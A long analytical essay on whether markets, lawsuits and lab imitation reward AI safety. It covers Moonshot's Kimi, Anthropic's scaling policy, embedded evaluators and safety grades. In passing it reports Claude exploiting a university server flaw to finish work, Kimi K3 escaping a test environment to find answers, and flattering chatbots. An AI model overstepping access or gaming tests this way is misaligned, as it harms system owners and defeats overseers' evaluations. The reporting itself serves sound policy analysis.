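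She has also said that "no one says 'we want a less safe product'", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. But customers who can't tell which of two models is safer may buy the less safe one because it's cheaper. Customers can punish a lab for an unsafe model only if they notice the fault, are harmed by it, know whose model caused it, and can switch to another lab.

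| Harm | Does the buyer notice? | Does the buyer suffer? | Can the buyer switch? | Can people trace it to the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Usually, sooner or later | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Flattery | Rarely | Yes, often with friends and family | Yes, but may not want to | Sometimes, from chat records |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | If the agent admits it or breaks something | Sometimes, but outsiders may suffer instead | Yes | Usually, if somebody kept logs |
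| Catastrophic misuse | Not beforehand | Along with everyone else | Yes, but it wouldn't protect them | Perhaps not |

The market is best at discouraging wrong answers. Programmers will try another model if the code they get from one keeps failing, so labs compete to reduce mistakes and advertise their progress. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it announced that false claims had fallen from 23.4% to 8.3% on a deliberately difficult test. But customers often ask about subjects they know little about, and they may not notice errors in the answers.

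Flattery is harder for the market to correct, because users often enjoy it.

Whether the market rewards safety in AI agents depends a lot on whose property they damage. A company whose agent deletes its customer records will complain at once. But when Claude used a security flaw in a university's server to finish some calculations, a paying customer would simply have received the results on time.

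Safeguards against catastrophic misuse can even put customers off. A biology student notices when a model refuses a harmless question about viruses, but not when it refuses to help a terrorist. Any terrorist who uses the model would prefer it without safeguards.

### What businesses look for

In surveys, business buyers mostly show concern for their own interests. Futurum, a technology research company, found that 52% of organisations looked for technical expertise in an AI supplier, 51% for good data handling and privacy, and 45% for a good price. Gartner's poll *When you evaluate AI software vendors, what is your top priority* had 70 respondents, of whom 36% chose performance and accuracy, 29% integration with other software, and 23% data privacy and security. Privacy serves buyers' own interests because it protects their secrets and customers. Gartner didn't offer safety for outsiders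 as an answer, so the poll can't show how many would have chosen it.

Large companies can usually switch between AI models or suppliers. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. More than 80% used at least three models or suppliers, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Survey on Enterprise AI*. More than a third preferred proprietary models, which customers can use only through the maker's service. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* that their reasons included faster improvement and data security, and that trust in frontier labs had grown.

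Companies' purchases are better evidence of what they value than their survey answers. Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into why. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

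These companies pay attention to safety where it affects them. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's output and proposed actions as untrusted and relies on several overlapping safeguards. OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model* reported that the company also sends difficult code reviews to an American frontier model and simpler ones to an older version of Kimi, which gave better results at a lower cost. A company that can build its own safeguards around a cheap model has less reason to pay a safety-focused lab for an expensive one.

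DoorDash's safeguards protect DoorDash and its customers, but they do nothing about criminals who download the same model. DoorDash has no commercial reason to worry about those criminals. Rogin and Frankel note in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that many advanced models now available for download have few safeguards. That hasn't held back sales of Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. Their share of the text processed by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, nearly tripled between January and August 2026, to almost 60%.

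Cursor may stop using Chinese models because of what it calls "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But Cursor said this to congressional investigators who wanted companies to rely less on Chinese AI, and its new owner, SpaceX, makes competing models. If Cursor drops the Chinese models, it would be hard to count that as a customer rewarding safety.

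Anthropic's rapid growth shows that plenty of companies will pay for expensive models from a safety-focused lab. But its models are also among the most capable, so its sales alone can't show how much safety contributed. Some people seem to choose a lab on principle, since Claude gained many users after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Researchers could measure how much safety matters to buyers by offering them two models with the same price and abilities, one of which had better safeguards for people other than the buyer.

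### Why Moonshot made its model worse at hacking

Moonshot, which wasn't founded as a safety-focused lab, limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

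The company then measured how the cuts affected the model's ability to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version succeeded on 81%.

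Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, compares the new model with two others. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks, so K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking even after the cuts. V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, solved 85.7%. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cuts, but fell behind because of them. Criminals can still download DeepSeek's model, or try to train Kimi on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

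Moonshot said it curbed the new Kimi model's hacking ability because it didn't want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Maier adds that the company compared Kimi with proprietary models that had been public for at least three months and said Kimi was still behind them. This standard resembles the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival does. As the best proprietary models improve, Moonshot can release models that are better at hacking and still keep to its principle.

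Moonshot also had several selfish reasons to be careful. After K3 came out in July, British and American government evaluators found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests, according to NIST, the American standards agency. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up the answers. The White House had meanwhile accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also considering a $5 billion share sale in Hong Kong with the help of Western banks. A major cyberattack using Kimi could have made all of these problems worse.

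Chinese regulation is a less likely explanation. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot would have had to choose its training data well before then, though it may have known the rules were coming.

Moonshot probably lost few customers by taking the precaution. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Some security companies might have paid for the missing hacking skills, but most businesses want a model to write software. Moonshot's decision is good evidence that an ordinary company will take a precaution that loses it little business to protect its reputation and its relations with governments. We can infer much less about whether Moonshot would accept a worse coding model for the sake of safety.

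### Can lawsuits fill the gap?

Courts can make a company pay for harm even when its customers are happy. On October 14, 2026, eight American states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say this can lead the chatbot to reinforce dangerous beliefs, give harmful medical advice and encourage people to hurt themselves or others. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and of creating a public nuisance.

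Arizona makes the legal claim that OpenAI let commercial priorities overshadow essential safety measures, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. No court has ruled on the claim.

OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading, age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that it would keep adding safeguards. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that the company also says 90% of teenagers who use ChatGPT do so only for learning, building skills or getting things done. Even if that is right, the other 10% probably include many of the teenagers the states are worried about.

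The lawsuits could make flattery less profitable. The states want OpenAI to give up profits it made from young users whom ChatGPT harmed, but that alone might not be enough. Suppose a flattering model earns a lab an extra $500 million, and there is a one in four chance that a court will make the lab pay. If the lab only has to return the money, its expected loss is $125 million, so flattery is still profitable. The total penalty would have to exceed $2 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. The states are also seeking damages and civil penalties, which could help raise the total.

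Lawsuits are slow, however. The states sued almost 18 months after OpenAI released and withdrew its most flattering version of GPT-4o. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general had already written to warn AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Labs that expect lawsuits may change their products before anyone wins a case.

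The threat of damages is too weak to deter the largest harms, however fast the courts work, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $20 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. That would be worth $200 billion to the world. But OpenAI is worth about $1.25 trillion, so its shareholders would gain at most 1% of that, or $12.5 billion. If the precaution cost $50 billion, they would lose money by paying for it, even though the world as a whole would be $150 billion better off.

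Insurance could help with smaller accidents. An insurer that had to pay for them would want to inspect a lab's precautions and could charge careless labs more. But insurers can go bankrupt too, so they limit what they will cover. The United States faces this problem with nuclear power. It requires plant operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but caps their total liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion. It relies on safety inspectors, rather than the threat of damages, to prevent worse accidents.

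The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge AI companies for disasters that nearly happened. If a small accident had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a $20 trillion disaster, a court could add $20 billion to the damages. The company would then pay for the risk in advance, since it couldn't cover the damages after an actual disaster. However, the court would have to estimate that probability, which even AI researchers can't do reliably.

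The eight states have also asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that these models are aligned with human values. Such an order could prevent a disaster that no damages could repair, but judges would have to decide whether a model was aligned.

### What aviation shows

Commercial aviation is an encouraging example of an industry where the market rewards safety. Airliner crashes get wide news coverage, and government investigators recover the flight recorders, work out the cause and publish it. Victims' families can sue. Regulators must approve a new design before it carries passengers, so manufacturers can't legally beat their rivals to market by skipping required tests. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that the worldwide risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77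 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better technology also helped, but airlines and manufacturers had strong reasons to adopt it.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can overcome all this. In 2011, Boeing was losing orders to a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it fitted new engines to its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing compensated with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Airlines didn't want to pay for pilots to retrain in simulators. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if its pilots had to, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the case as a precedent for self-regulation failing under competitive pressure.

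Airlines buying the Boeing 737 MAX could see that it would save them money on training, but not that it was dangerous. Switching to Airbus was difficult because Airbus had a long waiting list and the airlines' pilots already flew Boeings. The American regulator had also delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing employees.

The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than it would have spent on a second sensor and proper pilot training. Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to make the plane safe, but this could only influence managers who thought a crash was likely. An overconfident AI lab could underestimate its risks in the same way.

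AI companies also face less scrutiny after an accident than Boeing did. Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI cooperated, whereas air crash investigators can demand evidence by law. After the 737 MAX crashes, regulators kept the plane grounded until Boeing had fixed it. Kimi can't be withdrawn in the same way, because Moonshot can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

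## Do other labs copy a safety-focused lab?

Customers give labs little reason to protect outsiders, so a safety-focused lab needs other ways to influence its rivals. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible, then using "market-like forces" to spread them. He doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He considers the strategy successful if AI is less dangerous overall than it would be without Anthropic, and he doesn't claim that rivals will become as careful as Anthropic.

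### How one lab could influence the others

The simplest way for a safety-focused lab to influence other labs is to publish safety techniques they can use. A rival will probably adopt a technique if the publication explains it in enough detail, it works on the rival's models and it costs little. In 2022, Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of written principles. The method reduces the need for paid human raters, and Google researchers were testing a version of the idea in 2023. A technique that made models slower or less useful would spread less easily.

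Labs shared safety research before Anthropic existed, though. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI on human preferences that later became standard in building chatbots. A safety-focused lab adds the most when the research needs frontier models that other labs wouldn't provide for it.

Labs also compete for staff. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

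He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check his claim. But few people can do frontier research, and a lab that keeps losing them has a good reason to ask why. A practice helps a lab recruit only if applicants care about it and can see it before they join. One drawback is that if the people who care most about safety choose Anthropic, fewer are left to argue for it inside other labs. Jan Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning from OpenAI.

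Amodei says something similar happens "sometimes" with customers and the media. Journalists can embarrass a lab most easily when the comparison is simple, such as when one company publishes a safety report and another doesn't. xAI published its late report on Grok 4 after researchers at rival labs complained publicly.

Finally, Anthropic can publish detailed analyses of risk, which help officials and researchers to oversee the industry even if no rival does the same. For this to work, readers must be able to find mistakes in the analyses. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated AI research in a risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the survey's sample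 size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

METR published another assessment in November, this one about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessment led some people in the field to call for new regulation, but better information reduces the danger only if somebody with power acts on it.

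Amodei thinks the race to the top works best for the leading company, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### Who copied Anthropic's safety framework?

Safety frameworks are the best-known case of possible copying. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared all 12 frameworks on nine elements, including capability thresholds, security against theft of the model, and conditions for halting development. The table shows which dangers six of these frameworks covered in December 2025.

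| Company | First framework | Elements present, out of nine | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyberattacks |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 9 | Anthropic's list, plus harmful manipulation and misaligned models |
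| Meta | February 2025 | 9 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 6 | Malicious use; loss of control |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 4 | Malicious use, such as malware; harmful outputs, such as insecure code |

The frameworks have a lot in common, but Anthropic may not be the reason. The labs could all have taken the concept from METR, which introduced it in 2023. They also had similar problems to solve. Any lab that worries about a model helping to build weapons will need to decide how to test for that ability and what to do if the tests find it.

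Governments were also pressing labs to publish safety policies. In the autumn of 2023, Britain asked the leading companies to publish theirs before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind released its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. At that summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs that month, which suggests they were working to the governments' deadline.

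Anthropic's example still probably mattered, because governments find it easier to ask for something that a company has already done. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds, tests and a plan for when a company couldn't keep the risk low enough, much like the policy Anthropic had published eight months earlier. Williams and Freund also say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Most likely, METR and Anthropic shaped what companies promised, and governments got many of them to promise it. California has since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

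Government pressure had limits too. Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to 20, but at least eight of the 20 had not published a framework by December 2025. The French company Mistral, which signed in Seoul, still had none in mid-2026.

METR's comparison records whether a framework contains each element, but a company can include an element without doing much about it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its framework gave no person or body clear authority to act on them. They also found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. Writing a framework costs much less than hiring people to carry it out, so a lab can easily copy another lab's framework without putting it into practice.

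### Letting outsiders in

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, offer a clearer test because the two labs' announcements came so close together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed that every lab have them and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Within a day, Altman had promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement between competing labs.

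Altman was evidently responding to Anthropic, since two labs were unlikely to make the same unusual promise that weekend by chance. But both companies had reasons to make it. News of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, and both labs had begun to try the practice that Anthropic's pledge expanded. OpenAI had already let outside investigators in to study the attack. A METR staff member had spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in how it monitors its agents, and METR published the results in March.

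Anthropic acted on the pledge about a month later. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those its own risk assessment teams have. The company compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

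Even Anthropic was reluctant at first. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reported that both labs sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks, but it still gives most other evaluators less freedom than METR. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

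OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The terms differ from Anthropic's in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they study | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreed topic for each, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
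| Talking to employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone who isn't on an approved list |
| What is off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the access agreed for the assessment, including internal Slack messages |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | Apollo can publish, subject to redactions; Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

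OpenAI is giving outsiders valuable access, including to unreleased models and training data. But METR will study only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed more. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, said he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised that access.

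OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The program is a pilot, so OpenAI may come closer to Altman's promise. By early December, Anthropic had gone considerably further than OpenAI.

Here too, labs may have been responding to the government. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that by mid-October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. According to thezvi, OpenAI presented its program as meeting its commitments under that agreement and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example seems to have prompted a quick promise from OpenAI, its main rival, but OpenAI then followed a less demanding standard.

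### Do labs also copy each other's retreats?

If labs imitate a careful company when it adds safeguards, they may also imitate it when it weakens its promises. Weaker promises should be easier to copy than added safeguards, because they save money and rivals can justify them by pointing to the lab with the best reputation.

Anthropic's first framework allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in October 2024, was broader. Williams and Freund explain that it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind (in February 2025) and OpenAI (in April 2025) also made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

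In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their commitments. That July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

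The dates don't fully support that accusation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their conditions about a year before Anthropic dropped its pledge, so that decision can't have caused them. The two labs might have copied Anthropic's 2024 clause, but all three could have reached the same idea independently because they feared falling behind. So the evidence that labs copied each other's retreats is no better than the evidence that they copied each other's frameworks.

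In its new framework, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can match them at a similar cost. This promise should help good practices spread. If every lab made it, an improvement at one lab could reach all the others even if customers didn't notice it. However, the cost condition could rule out some of the most valuable safeguards.

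### Has the gap between labs narrowed?

If rivals are copying Anthropic, they should be catching up with it on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes grades that allow a rough comparison.

For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3. They used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey, which five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. Seven experts graded companies in the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas.

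The table compares these scores with the ones in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, for the seven companies in both editions.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Gap to Anthropic, 2025 | Gap to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | – | – |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
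| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | 2.02 | 1.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | 2.27 | 2.19 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | 1.41 | 2.01 |

Five of the six other companies moved closer to Anthropic, and they did it by improving, since Anthropic's score hardly changed. This is roughly what a race to the top would look like. But xAI's score fell so far that the average gap with Anthropic only shrank from 1.45 points to 1.39.

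The recent trend is also less encouraging. Since the December 2025 edition of the institute's index, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, and only Meta's has risen. Some of the decline may come from changes in the index, which gained a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. These changes could easily account for a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

The grades are a better measure of how well a company documents its precautions than of how safe its models are. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and can't always distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. A lab could therefore gain points by publishing a better framework without changing how it trains models. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index doesn't suit companies with open models (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).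 The evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face and the arrival of embedded evaluators.

### Is copying enough?

In April 2025, Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, warned against relying on a race to the top. He accepted that competition can fix faults that customers see, such as GPT-4o's flattery, and that a lab that solves such a problem puts pressure on the others to solve it too. But he argued that competition can make labs safer without making all of them safe enough. He noted that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, which is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

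The 2026 grades fit his objection. No company got more than a C+ overall, and the best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was a D+. Even if OpenAI caught up with Anthropic completely, both might still be unprepared to control such AI.

A company that doesn't copy the others' precautions can also undo much of the benefit. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance that at least one of them causes one is 41%. If four labs copy precautions that cut their own risk to 1%, the total falls to 14%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth lab. Deliberate misuse would be even harder to prevent, since terrorists could use the fifth lab's model if it was as capable as the others.

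The best reply is that Amodei never claimed good examples would be enough. Cutting the risk of an accident from 41% to 14% would be an enormous achievement, even though 14% is still far too high. Amodei also wants laws to bind the companies that don't follow a good example, and legislators can more easily require a precaution once one lab has shown that it works. Adler thinks a race to the top should be combined with minimum standards for everyone. They disagree mainly about how much a good example can achieve before there are rules.

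That depends partly on how capable the careless company's models are. More careful labs and governments have some time to prepare for the dangers if those models are a year behind the best, but very little if they are at the frontier. xAI signed the Seoul commitments, published a framework and joined the White House agreement, yet its safety score fell by almost half in a year.

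## What has Anthropic done when safety was costly?

A safety-focused lab can lead by example only if it takes precautions that an ordinary company would skip, which usually means giving something up. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. He had listed examples in October, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had listed decisions that seemed at odds with Anthropic's mission, including $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. In his reply, which thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said that such deals were ordinary business and that the year's sacrifices far outweighed them.

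### Models and customers it gave up

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first at a time when it had little income. Nobody can say how much business it lost, because a company that small might have struggled to serve millions of users.

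The most expensive delay since then involved Mythos, a class of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic first had such models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners, who could use them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The public did not get access until June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei says that releasing the model to everyone at once would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

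His estimate is plausible, since for about four months Anthropic had a better model than the one it sold to most customers. But no outsider has measured the loss, which may have been smaller than it looks. Anthropic ran short of computing power in the third quarter. If it was already short in the spring, selling Mythos widely would have left less capacity for its other models. A major cyberattack using Mythos would also have brought lawsuits and angry governments. thezvi accepts that Amodei's examples came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

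Later, in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from the same two models, the company's newest frontier models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The government lifted its controls on June 30.

Some safeguards cost Anthropic money every day. It filters requests about biology so strictly that, Amodei says, biologists joke about it and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. A strict filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones because dangerous ones are so rare. If one biology request in 100,000 comes from somebody planning an attack, a filter that catches nearly all of these but also blocks 1% of harmless requests will block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Amodei says that months of work on the filters haven't solved this problem, and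 that Anthropic intends to keep them anyway.

In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through other countries. Amodei estimates that the ban cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. He justified it by saying such sales could help China's military and intelligence services. The ban may also protect Anthropic from competitors who train their models on Claude's answers, though Amodei says this copying isn't a major commercial threat. He called Anthropic the only frontier lab with such a restriction, and in October 2026 he still knew of no rival that had followed.

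### The promise to pause

Anthropic's most ambitious promise was to stop building more capable models if it couldn't make them safe. It made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published on September 19, 2023. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic's safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

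The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models with certain dangerous abilities. ASL-3, for example, included protection against people using a model to make biological weapons. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it was about to reach a level without the safeguards ready. The policy had an emergency exception, which Anthropic widened in 2024.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted to small lapses in following its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

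A more serious dispute concerned the higher levels, which Anthropic had left mostly undefined. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. The deadline mattered because a company that reaches a limit before defining it will be tempted to set it a little higher.

Anthropic dropped this promise in March 2025. It said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so defining a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, without having fully defined ASL-4.

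Critics accused Anthropic of quietly abandoning a commitment. The company had recorded the change in the policy's changelog, but its website summary mentions only the new promise to reconsider thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic didn't violate the policy in force when it released Opus 4. It had also done part of the work, since the March update added a higher threshold for helping state weapons programs. But anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise had reason to feel misled.

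Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger of biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. That may be right, but Anthropic changed the standard just as it was about to apply.

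The policy did make Anthropic more careful in other ways. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing staff to develop better filters for dangerous requests. The company also applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, though it could have used the doubt as an excuse to wait.

By early 2026, Anthropic was approaching a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy that carried much stricter safety requirements. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make the case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, it said Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of the policy, which replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the pledge to pause.

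### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes essentially the same argument about collective action as Askell and colleagues. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors continued.

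Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had only weak evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. It had hoped governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time it needed them, but governments had moved slowly. A company may be unable to build some of those safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has concluded that nobody can yet protect a model against theft by the most capable states.

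In an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but became more positive. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean a very expensive pause. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and they think it is better to be honest about this than to keep a promise that nobody will follow. But they also believe that Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks without the pledge. Under the pledge, releasing such a model would have caused a scandal, and a real pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously.

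They also explain that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic once promised to protect its models against theft by foreign states when they reached higher levels of capability, but now only recommends this for the industry as a whole.

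The strongest argument against dropping the pledge is that a promise to pause matters most when a lab has a lot to lose by pausing. A lab with no close rivals can pause without losing much, so it hardly needs a promise. Anthropic said it withdrew the pledge because rivals were racing ahead, but that is when the pledge would have mattered. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so their existence can't have been a surprise.

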